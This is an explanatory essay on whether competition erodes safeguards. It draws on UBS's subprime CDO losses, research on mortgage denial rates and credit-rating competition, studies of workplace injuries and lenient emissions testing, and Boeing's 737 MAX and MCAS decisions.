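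The business was a carry trade: borrowing cheaply to buy something that pays slightly more. UBS could borrow cheaply because it had a strong credit rating, and it charged its trading desks little for the money. The margin on each dollar was thin, so the positions had to be enormous to produce a worthwhile profit. At a margin of 0.2 percentage points a year, for example, $50 billion would have earned $100 million. UBS eventually wrote down $21.7 billion on these slices, which equals more than 200 years of profit at $100 million a year.

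The super senior slice of a CDO was less safe than it looked. Suppose a CDO is made up entirely of slices of mortgage pools, and each slice starts to lose money when losses in its pool pass 5% and is worthless when they reach 10%. Suppose also that the lower 40% of the CDO absorbs losses before the super senior slice does. If every pool loses 7%, the CDO loses 40% of its value, which uses up all of that protection but leaves the super senior slice untouched. At 8%, the super senior slice loses a third of its value, and at 10% it is worthless.

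An ordinary AAA company bond does not behave like this, and UBS's risk measures did not account for the difference. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the rating agencies had not accounted for it in their ratings either.

UBS bought protection against losses, but for many positions it covered only the first 2% to 4%. If a $1 billion holding lost 10%, protection on the first 4% would pay $40 million and the bank would lose the other $60 million. UBS nevertheless treated such holdings as fully protected in its reports and counted them as zero. As a result, senior managers had no overview of the bank's total subprime exposure.

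### Expanding while others withdrew

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | UBS finds its largest competitive gap in fixed income. Senior managers discuss limiting the growth of the balance sheet but set no hard limit. |
| Third quarter of 2006 | Some competitors begin to reduce their securitisation business and their exposure to American housing. |
| March 2007 | A UBS risk committee rejects hard balance-sheet limits for the time being. |
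| May 2007 | Fixed-income managers write a paper that predicts considerable growth in securitisation and a need for much higher risk limits. |
| Second quarter of 2007 | UBS adds more super senior slices. |
| Early August 2007 | UBS recognises how large its exposure is. |
| Mid-2008 | Write-downs since the start of 2007 reach about $42.8 billion. |

Fixed-income managers at UBS had noticed signs of trouble in the housing market but remained convinced that their own strategies carried little risk. Some competitors withdrew in 2006, and UBS might have followed if it had simply been copying them. But it compared itself with the firms that earned the most revenue, and a competitor that quietly cut its exposure would not rise in that ranking.

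The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers had consciously taken incalculable risks just to earn bigger bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. UBS's further purchases in the second quarter of 2007 support this finding, since people who expected a collapse would hardly have bought more. The regulator still ruled that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct, because it had neither assessed the risks correctly nor limited them adequately.

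Of the three routes from fear to a weaker safeguard, the evidence therefore fits reduced search best. The main safeguards existed on paper, and most of them failed to detect the problem:

- **Value at risk**, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in normal conditions, gave the hedged super senior slices a value of about zero, so they disappeared from key reports.
- **Stress tests** used shocks based on past data. The bank had considered harsher assumptions and rejected them as unrealistic.
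- **Approval of new deals** came late. For some hedging trades, the process started only after UBS already held the slices, so a refusal would have made little difference.
- **The bank's own analysts** published gloomy findings about the subprime market, but risk managers did not act on them. The analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so they gave no direct warning about the slices that did the most damage.

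UBS came close to identifying its mortgage risks in time. After one of its hedge funds, Dillon Read Capital Management, lost money on mortgage securities, the bank's internal auditors told a risk committee how quickly losses could wipe out the slices beneath an AAA slice. The committee asked whether the investment bank was running similar risks, but it didn't get an answer until after the crisis had begun.

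Lack of time also played some part. Traders wanted quick, favourable decisions, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought that controllers tended to check as quickly and as little as possible. UBS's computer systems also struggled to keep up with the number of trades and the new products, although the Commission did not think this caused the losses. The business mostly outgrew safeguards that UBS had barely changed, and it is hard to identify one that UBS removed.

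### How much did the chase matter?

The regulator called the growth strategy a catalyst and said pressure to regain ground lost to competitors had created conditions for other mistakes. It did not estimate how much of the loss the pressure caused, and UBS had not weighed the causes against one another.

A breakdown of the losses helps to set an upper limit. The regulator put the combined losses of Dillon Read and the unit that managed UBS's cash at about $21.1 billion, and attributed 22% of all write-downs to Dillon Read. The split between the two shown below is calculated from those figures.

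| Part of UBS | Approximate write-down | Link with the effort to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Super senior slices in the investment bank | $21.7 billion | Direct, since fixed income was the business trying to close the gap |
| Unit that managed the bank's cash | $11.7 billion | Weak, since it was investing spare cash in securities it thought it could sell quickly |
| Dillon Read Capital Management | $9.4 billion | Indirect, since it was a new venture for wealthy clients |

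Around half the losses came from outside the business that was trying to catch up. The cash managers did not have the same competitive goal, but they made a similar error about AAA securities. They assumed they could sell their holdings within a month at an acceptable price, which turned out to be impossible.

The bank had caused part of its own weakness by setting up Dillon Read, which took skills away from the fixed-income business. That business then had to rebuild those skills while catching up with competitors. Closing the fund and absorbing its positions in 2007 took up senior managers' attention when they could still have cut the mortgage exposure.

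Pay is another possible cause. *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008* includes a statement in which the bank admitted putting too much emphasis on growth, and mentioned its pay systems and performance targets in particular. Traders could count the income from super senior slices immediately, while the losses might come years later or never. This would have encouraged them to build up the positions even if UBS had led every league table. The regulator rejected the idea that managers knowingly endangered the bank for bonuses, but that does not rule out pay as a cause, because pay can also make people less curious about a profitable trade.

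The effect of cheap funding is harder to separate from the effect of competition. UBS charged all its businesses the same favourable rate for internal funding, partly to support the investment bank's growth, while competitors generally charged their own desks more. A higher rate might have made the carry trade unprofitable regardless of what anyone thought about rivals, but UBS kept the rate low partly because it wanted to catch up.

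Shared optimism is probably the strongest alternative explanation. The regulator concluded that almost all market participants, including supervisors, had misjudged the same risks. Merrill Lynch and Citigroup also kept super senior slices, and the CDO business depended on firms willing to do so, at least towards the end of the boom. Fear of falling behind cannot easily explain why firms ahead of UBS made a similar mistake. But UBS's write-downs were far higher than those of most competitors. The shared error may have caused most of the damage, and the effort to catch up may have made UBS's error larger.

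Keeping super senior slices may also have made the league table misleading. Some of the revenue UBS was trying to match probably came from CDO deals that worked only because firms such as Merrill Lynch and Citigroup kept these slices, which seemed safe but paid too little to attract investors. UBS was right about how much its rivals earned, but the revenue figures did not show how much they could lose on those slices.

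Accounts differ on whether the managers were merely mistaken. Tobias Straumann, a historian who studied the case for UBS, broadly agreed with the regulator. According to WealthBriefing's *UBS Cites Cultural Failings, Complacent Management In Probing New Report*, he concluded that the managers were complacent and that there was no evidence they had acted like gamblers. The journalist Lukas Haessig was harsher. In his account, management received warnings about risky mortgage positions from 2002 onwards, and a proposal for a rigorous stress test was shelved because of internal disagreements. If he is right, the bank had more chances to examine these risks than the official version suggests. Neither UBS nor the regulator was a disinterested judge, since the regulator relied heavily on UBS's own investigation and had missed the danger itself.

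### "Still dancing"

The best-known remark about competition before the crisis came from Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, which was not lagging behind its rivals. In July 2007, he told the *Financial Times* that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that his bank was "still dancing". People often quote this as an admission that Citigroup knowingly took part in the mortgage bubble.

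Prince, however, was talking about loans that financed takeovers by private equity firms. He later told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that no bank could credibly have withdrawn from that business alone. He could see that conditions would change, but continued because he thought stopping would hurt his bank without stopping anyone else. The problem at UBS was different, because its fixed-income managers saw much less need to stop.

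Better information would not have solved the problem as he described it, because he already expected easy credit to end. He needed some assurance that the other banks would stop lending too. But he gave this explanation after the crisis, when it suited him to present Citigroup's choices as unavoidable. A bank can also usually lend somewhat less without leaving a market.

### When new mortgage lenders came to town

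Testing whether competition generally weakens lending standards requires evidence from more than one bank. American mortgage lending provides it, because federal law requires most lenders in metropolitan areas to report the applications they receive and what they decide. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) uses reports on more than 50 million applications in 387 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2006.

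They measured lending standards mainly by the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turned down. This is a rough guide, because lenders may also approve more people when the applicants are better, without loosening their standards. Outsiders can rarely observe the screening itself, a difficulty that *Loan Origination Time* (2020) also raises.

To study competition, the researchers divided the lenders in each area into incumbents, which were active at the start of the year, and entrants, which arrived during it. They compared changes in the incumbents' denial rate with the entrants' share of applications. Their model controlled for permanent differences between areas, yearly national changes, house prices, incomes, unemployment, population, and the numbers of lenders and applications.

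Among subprime lenders, incumbents turned down fewer applicants when entrants' share of applications was higher. The link was modest but statistically significant, with an estimated coefficient of −0.149. A rise of 12 percentage points in entrants' share, one standard deviation, was associated with a fall of about 1.8 percentage points in incumbents' refusal rate. Since incumbents refused 51% of applicants on average, this would mean about 492 refusals for every 1,000 applications instead of 510.

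The relationship was weaker still among prime lenders, which serve people with better credit records. The coefficient for these lenders was −0.023 and was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. For all lenders together, it was slightly positive and not statistically distinguishable from zero, although Dell’Ariccia and colleagues described it as an increase in denial rates.

Other changes were at least as important in the subprime market:

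| A rise of one standard deviation in | Change in subprime denial rate |
|---|---|
| Number of loan applications | About 4 percentage points lower |
| Number of competing lenders | About 3 points lower |
| Share of loans sold within a year, from 2004 | About 2.3 points lower |
| Growth in house prices | About 2 points lower |
| Entrants' share of applications (incumbents only) | About 1.8 points lower |

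These figures come from different models, so they cannot be added together. The row for loan sales concerns securitisation, the main rival explanation for loose mortgage lending. A lender that soon sells a loan has less reason to care whether the borrower repays it. From 2004, when lenders sold far more subprime loans, the estimated effect of loan sales was nearly twice as large as before. This explanation works well for lenders that passed on their loans, but less well for UBS, which lost money on securities it kept.

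The entry model did not include loan sales. If new lenders preferred areas where loans were easy to sell, the estimated effect of entry would include part of the effect of securitisation. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, an earlier draft by Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2008), shows that the link with the total number of competitors still held when the researchers accounted for loan sales.

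Entry could also lower incumbents' denial rates without any change in their standards. If the new lenders were more lenient and attracted the weakest applicants, incumbents would be left with stronger applicants and turn down a smaller share of them. Subprime entrants did turn down a slightly smaller share of applicants than incumbents, 47% on average compared with 51%.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers tried to account for changes in the applicants. They used 5.4 million applications from 2000 to build a model of how income, loan size, loan purpose and other characteristics affected a lender's decision, then compared later denial rates with the model's predictions. The links with applications and the number of competitors remained. But the data contained no credit scores, and the model explained very little about which subprime applicants lenders refused, so it could correct for only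 part of the change in applicants. The finding about market entry did not use this correction.

The evidence on reverse causation was more reassuring. Past denial rates were almost unrelated to the entry of new lenders, so there was little sign that high denial rates attracted lenders by leaving many rejected applicants to serve.

The effect of the number of competitors, as distinct from entry, depends on the method. In one test, which used the number and income of people moving into an area to isolate changes in demand for subprime loans, the link between more competitors and lower denial rates disappeared. In the 2008 draft, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues had used applications for prime loans for the same purpose, and the link remained at about half its usual size.

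Changes in how the entry result was presented are another reason for caution. The 2008 abstract gave the arrival of "new, large lenders" as a cause, and the draft defined entrants as lenders among the country's 20 largest. The 2009 draft gave identical estimates for new lenders in general, so they are not separate evidence about large firms. The published article, *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), presents the boom mainly as a matter of demand. Its abstract reports that where demand for credit grew faster, denial rates were lower and lenders gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. It does not mention entry. The demand result is therefore safer to rely on than the entry result, which is suggestive.

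Even if the entry of new lenders did loosen standards, that does not show that incumbents were afraid. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues wrote that rivals with cheaper funding "forced" local lenders to cut standards. On average, entrants paid 2.7% for funding and incumbents paid 2.9%. That difference makes competitive pressure plausible, but nobody asked the lenders what they believed about the newcomers.

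### Why more lenders can mean either tighter or looser standards

Economic theories differ on whether competition makes banks take more risk. One theory is that more competition makes lenders stricter. Suppose each bank's check catches 80% of bad borrowers, the banks make their errors independently, and a bad borrower keeps applying until a bank agrees to lend. The borrower's chance of getting a loan is 20% with one bank, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Each bank therefore has to worry that other banks have already refused many of its applicants, and it may tighten its standards or charge more.

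A lending boom can weaken a bank's worry about lending to applicants its rivals have rejected. If 30 out of 100 applicants are other banks' rejects, checking carefully may be worth the cost. If 100 new borrowers then enter the market, the rejects make up only 15% of applicants. In a model that Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez published in 2006, banks may respond by lending to everyone without screening, even if none of them fears its rivals. Lending this way can benefit borrowers and banks on average, but it leaves the banking system with worse loans and a higher risk of a crisis.

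The model fits the contrast between the prime and subprime markets fairly well. Every bank can see prime borrowers' credit histories, so it knows more about applicants whom other banks have refused. In the subprime market, where information was worse, more applications were associated with lower denial rates. In the prime market, they were associated with higher denial rates, though that link disappeared after correction for changes in the applicants.

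Low interest rates seem to have strengthened the effect of the boom. In the 2008 draft, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that the link between applications and falling subprime denial rates was stronger when the US central bank's interest rate was low. Their estimates imply it was more than twice as strong at 1% as at 5%.

Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that competition makes banks take more risk by reducing the value of a banking licence. A bank that expects years of high profits has good reason to avoid failure, and competition reduces those profits. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that competition also lowers the interest that borrowers pay. Borrowers with cheaper loans have less need to gamble to repay them, which makes the bank's loans safer. Which effect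 is larger may differ between markets, so we can infer little about risk from the number of competitors unless we also know what they are competing over.

### Did competition make credit ratings worse?

UBS trusted the AAA label, so the standards of the agencies that awarded it also matter. The company or bank issuing a security usually pays for its rating and can switch to another agency. An agency that is losing customers may therefore be tempted to rate more generously. But an agency also depends on its reputation, because investors have little use for ratings that do not predict default.

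In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied what happened when Fitch became a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which had long dominated the market for rating corporate bonds. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn compared the two established agencies' ratings across industries and over time. Where Fitch had gained a larger share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and the ratings became worse predictors of default and less closely related to bond yields.

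Differences between industries may explain what looks like a leader lowering its standards to defend its position. Fitch did not gain customers at random, and some industries may have had features that both attracted Fitch and went with higher ratings. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang made this objection in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries.

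The two teams disagree mostly about whether Fitch's presence caused the generous ratings that tended to accompany it in the period they studied. Becker and Milbourn's finding of weaker predictions is harder to dismiss by explaining only why ratings were high, since an industry's ratings can be both high and accurate. But hidden differences between industries could affect accuracy too.

Both studies concern ordinary corporate bonds, which have many well-known issuers. CDOs were new and complicated, and a few large banks brought the agencies a great deal of business. The agencies may have been more tempted to please customers when rating CDOs, but they also had more room for honest error, because nobody had seen how these securities behaved when house prices fell nationally.

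An agency's forced exit would provide the same test in reverse. If competition had been inflating ratings, the remaining agencies should become stricter once a rival has gone. India's securities regulator created similar conditions in 2022, when it ordered Brickwork Ratings to wind down after finding fault with its work. But such an order also warns the other agencies to be careful, so if their ratings became stricter afterwards, it would be difficult to tell whether the cause was reduced competition or fear of the regulator.

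## Workplace safety and emissions tests in competitive markets

Injury records and inspection results cover thousands of ordinary firms, so researchers can use them to see whether safeguards usually weaken when competition increases.

### Tariff cuts and safety violations

A cut in import tariffs makes foreign goods cheaper, which exposes firms to stronger competition in some industries but not in others. A single firm has little influence over when this happens, so tariff cuts are a useful natural experiment.

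*The impact of product market competition on workplace safety* (Islam, Loriot and Rahman, 2025) found that violations of workplace safety standards increased after tariff cuts. More generally, firms facing intense competition broke the standards more often and paid higher penalties. The size of the effect depended heavily on whether a firm competed by cutting costs or by differentiating its products. Pressure from stock analysts strengthened the effect, and unions reduced it.

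According to Fox School of Business (2025), Mao found that competition from Chinese imports raised injury rates among American workers between 2002 and 2011, but less so at firms with more distinctive products. Such firms can probably keep customers without cutting prices, so they have less need to save money on safety. Mao also found that import competition reduced safety investment and that heavy drinking increased, especially among men. Mao's explanation is that workers who fear for their jobs follow safety procedures less carefully. If so, competition can weaken safeguards even when no manager decides to drop them.

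Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same kind of event. They counted penalties for all kinds of misconduct at 8,427 listed American firms from 2000 to 2018. Safety violations were the most common, at about 40% of cases. The researchers compared firms affected by 36 large tariff cuts, each at least three times the size of the typical cut in the same industry, with other firms over the three years before and after each cut. Penalties at the affected firms fell by about 18.6% relative to the others.

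Chen and colleagues also measured competition by how closely a firm's description of its own products matched recent changes in its rivals' descriptions. Firms facing more competition by this measure had lower injury rates and seemed to spend more on safety. The researchers explain that customers, workers and investors can more easily leave a firm that misbehaves when they have alternatives. Sales grew more slowly after violations, especially in competitive markets.

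The two tariff studies are hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues' tariff test combined safety violations with fraud, pollution and other offences, so it does not show that safety violations fell. The result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers avoid claiming that competition caused the improvement. Their database also omits penalties below $5,000, which probably excludes many minor safety fines. However, both studies depend on what inspectors found, so a firm that was never inspected would have no recorded violations.

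Managers seem to notice these tariff cuts. Chen and colleagues cite research by Flammer showing that firms often mentioned greater competitive pressure in their annual reports after large tariff cuts.

### Small plants and dangerous jobs

Injury rates can be measured without an inspector's visit. In *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, McManus and Schaur (2014) used them to study American factories as imports from China grew between 1996 and 2007. They estimated that this growth added about one injury or illness a year for every 100 workers at the smallest plants, and half as many on average across all plants. They found no clear increase at the largest plants.

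McManus and Schaur explain this by the risk of closure. Many costs of an injury come later, through higher insurance premiums, lost productivity and a worse reputation, and a firm that has closed does not pay them. Suppose an injury will cost a firm $10,000 a year for five years if it stays open. The firm can expect to pay about $43,000 if it has a 5% chance of closing each year, but only about $19,400 if it has a 30% chance, although the worker is hurt just as badly. Competition therefore makes injuries cheaper for a struggling firm when it most needs extra output.

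This need not conflict with Audia and Greve's finding that small shipbuilders expanded less when their returns fell. A small firm can be both cautious with its money and careless about safety because each may help it stay open a little longer.

The pattern reverses at the level of whole industries. Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, found that industries with more Chinese import competition had lower injury rates. These industries also had a larger share of safe jobs, which suggests that imports displaced dangerous jobs first.

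Both findings can be true. Suppose an industry has 100 dangerous jobs, where 10% of workers are injured each year, and 100 safe jobs, where 2% are. The overall rate is 6%. Imports then eliminate half the dangerous jobs, and the surviving plants speed up work, which raises the injury rate in the remaining dangerous jobs to 12%. The overall rate falls to 5.3%, even though no job has become safer. The evidence from individual plants is more useful for studying corner-cutting because it comes closer to following the same jobs over time.

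Even at plant level, safety may worsen because money is short rather than because a firm faces a rival. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) compared workplaces of the same firm in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. Reported injuries increased when a state raised its corporate tax, although a tax rise involves no new competitor. Tax cuts had no similar effect.

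### Earnings targets

Listed firms also face pressure to meet analysts' earnings forecasts, because missing one even slightly can sharply lower their share price. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below forecast.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether workers are injured more often when firms try to avoid missing analysts' earnings forecasts. They matched injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the earnings of each workplace's parent company, which gave them 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 firms. They focused on firms that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because these were the most likely to have made a special effort to meet it.

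Injury rates were roughly 12% higher at firms that just reached their earnings forecast than at other firms, with estimates ranging from 5% to 15%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that, in the raw data, about one worker in 24 had a recorded injury at firms that just reached the forecast, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. Among the firms that just reached it, injuries were more common where output per worker was higher and where discretionary spending was cut unusually. Discretionary spending includes safety training but also much else, so these cuts are only a rough sign that firms cut safety budgets.

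This study measures pressure to hit a target, not fear of a rival. A firm can come close to missing a forecast because a competitor took its customers, but also because of a recession or an overoptimistic analyst. The two pressures may reinforce each other, since Islam and colleagues found that competition did more damage where firms also faced pressure from analysts.

The pressure is also inferred from the result. Firms that narrowly missed their forecasts presumably felt much the same pressure, yet they were in the comparison group with lower injury rates. One possible reason is that the other firms met their forecasts by working faster and spending less. Caskey and Ozel think that managers and workers lose sight of safety while chasing the target. Madsen gives a similar explanation for why airlines had the most accidents when their finances were near target.

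### Garages that pass too many cars

Competition is easier to measure in emissions testing, because researchers can count the rivals near each garage. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Because the price is fixed, garages can attract drivers by testing leniently but not by charging less. A satisfied customer may also return for repairs, which can cost more than $2,200 a year for one car.

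Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. After allowing for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, they also found that each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that a little over one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed.

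An honest garage might pass more cars if it had better customers or more time for repairs. To rule this out, Bennett and colleagues used a difference in the test rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which shows that the computer has not yet rechecked the car. Cars built up to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, but newer cars were allowed only one, so erasing the codes worked less often on them.

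| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each extra garage nearby |
|---|---|
| Cars built up to 2000 | 0.25 percentage points higher |
| Cars built from 2001 | Almost none |
| Established garages | 0.07 points higher |
| Garages open for a year or less | 0.29 points higher |

Competition raised pass rates only where cheating was easier, which is strong evidence that cheating explains the increase. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

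New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few loyal customers, and 40% closed within a year. With no competitors nearby, however, their pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than that of established garages. The struggle to survive seems to have affected leniency most when customers could go elsewhere.

Emissions testers who cut corners please their customers, just as credit rating agencies please the companies that pay them by giving generous ratings. Drivers want to pass, and other people breathe most of the pollution, so Chen and colleagues' argument that customers will punish misconduct fails here.

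The effect in New York is small, but Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found a much larger one in Chile. The Chilean government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area, and about half the areas have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* analysed over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a new company entered an area, a car's chance of passing at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from about 90% to 95%, so the failure rate roughly halved.

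Most of the change came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. This may explain why the results differ from those in New York, where most of the damage may already have happened. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing companies.

The timing in Chile comes unusually close to showing an effect of fear. Existing testing companies knew about a year in advance that a competitor was coming, and their pass rates began to rise at least six months before it opened and could take any of their customers. Barahona and colleagues suggest that the companies were building a reputation for easy passes, so expecting a rival was enough to weaken the test.

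Air pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20%, which seems a lot for five extra passes in every 100 tests. The government usually admitted new companies because the number of cars was growing, so heavier traffic may account for some of the increase. The researchers found no effect on road accidents, possibly because drivers who learn of faulty brakes repair them or drive more carefully, even if the car passes.

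### Do safer firms survive?

If careless firms went out of business, competition would eventually correct the problem. Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, tested whether such firms do fail, using records of more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. They measured safety by claims for disabling injuries, such as those that keep a worker off the job for at least three days.

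Organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. The advantage was greatest among large, old organisations, which could best afford to be safe. Rosbach (2020) reports in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that organisations with more than 100 employees were better off with claims than without until the claims cost just over $9 million a quarter. Those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing, and expensive claims were more likely to threaten young, small or fast-growing organisations.

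Pagell and colleagues could not tell from their data why organisations with claims lasted longer. Injuries need not have helped them survive, since a firm with plenty of orders works more hours and is therefore likely to have both more injuries and better prospects. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the market reliably removes unsafe employers.

It is also weak evidence that improving safety would put firms out of business. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel et al., 2012) found that random inspections reduced injuries without measurable job losses. Because the workplaces were chosen at random, the study is a better guide to what happens when a typical workplace has to become safer, although inspections may require much less than full safety would.

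### Unions, insurance premiums and government contracts

Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker under three conditions. Among firms that just reached their forecasts, injury rates were about 6.4% lower in highly unionised industries than in others, and nearly 5% lower in states where employers pay high premiums to insure workers against injury. Caskey and Ozel's *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) reports premiums of $0.88 per $100 of wages in North Dakota and $3.48 in California. The link was also weaker at firms that did a lot of business with the government, which can refuse contracts to firms with poor safety records.

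All three make an injury more costly to the firm or harder for managers to ignore. An insurance premium or a lost contract also gives a distant risk a monetary figure that a finance department will notice.

The evidence is strongest for unions. Islam and colleagues found that unions reduced the harm from competition, and in the tax study, injuries rose most where unions were weak. However, unions were not randomly assigned to firms, and unionised industries differ from others in many ways, so other factors may explain part of these results. Unions can also help workers report injuries, which would make unionised workplaces look worse than they are. High premiums and government contracts, by contrast, give firms a reason to hide injuries as well as to prevent them, so some of their apparent benefit may reflect underreporting.

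Competition may make safety harder to improve. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* describes a randomised trial in 12,761 small and medium-sized Chilean firms. Some managers received a letter about working with their staff on safety, along with pamphlets to hand out about the firm's main hazards. Accidents per worker fell by 15% compared with firms that received nothing, and the effect was strongest in markets with fewer competitors. The researchers suggest that cooperation between managers and workers depends on both sides expecting the relationship to last, which is less likely where firms are fighting to survive. The trial did not randomise competition, so other differences between the markets could also explain the pattern.

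## Boeing's 737 MAX and the Airbus A320neo

The injury and emissions studies cover thousands of firms but rarely show what managers were thinking. For Boeing, investigators have emails that help show this. Two of the company's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software that most pilots had never heard of repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

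Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, and it is harsher in tone than an accident report. It blames competition with Airbus for many of Boeing's choices, but the records support this better for some decisions than for others.

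### Updating an old aircraft

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with new engines that were expected to use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing did not seem worried at first. In January 2011, James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told staff that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably build an entirely new small aircraft by the end of the decade.

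That spring, according to the *New York Times*, the head of American Airlines told Boeing's chief executive that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s if Boeing made them. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

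The A320neo was a real competitive threat, and the timing of Boeing's decision shows that it influenced the choice of the MAX. The MAX was also the cheaper option, as one analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to introduce and a new aircraft about $10 billion. But re-engining was already cheaper in January, when Albaugh preferred a new design, so cost alone does not explain the decision.

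Airbus had also chosen an old design, and doing so did not in itself mean cutting corners. But apart from its engines, the main attraction of Boeing's new aircraft was its similarity to the previous 737, so any safety improvement that made it less similar would be harder to justify.

### Why the engines led to MCAS

The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher up. This made the nose more likely to rise when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires a smooth response.

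Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and it acted only at high speed and in conditions that airline pilots seldom meet.

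In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Managers approved a version of MCAS that worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as the earlier version could.

The MAX had a sensor for angle of attack on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down. Boeing had already built a more cautious version for a military refuelling tanker:

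| | Tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One |
| Stabiliser movements | One per activation | Repeated |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Carry out the emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

In its safety assessment, Boeing did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault, and respond within four seconds. But in a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this test in internal documents for years without telling the FAA.

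Engineers noticed the weakness too. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, another engineer acknowledged that a pilot could fight it and end up with the aircraft badly out of balance, but did not consider this a safety problem. Those at a meeting two days later concluded that other systems would respond to a faulty sensor, so MCAS needed no redesign.

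These discussions were about engineering rather than Airbus or cost, so any effect of competition on the choice of one sensor is an inference. Software that compares two sensors needs a response for when they disagree. If that response were a new warning, it might have required more training, which could have made a second sensor less attractive. The record fits people searching less for risks better than it fits them knowingly accepting danger, because they asked the right questions and then relied on an untested assumption about pilots.

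### The promise of no simulator training

When a manufacturer updates an aircraft, the FAA decides how much extra training pilots need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft.

Simulator training would have been slow as well as expensive. Even in January 2020, only 34 full-motion MAX simulators existed worldwide, and American Airlines had one for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the previous model interchangeably. It also agreed to cover certain costs of training beyond ten hours.

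The House committee estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. The committee seems too confident in this figure, which includes 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Without them, the total is $280 million. The committee also assumed that simulator training would have triggered the $1 million payment, but pilots might still have been able to fly both models after that training.

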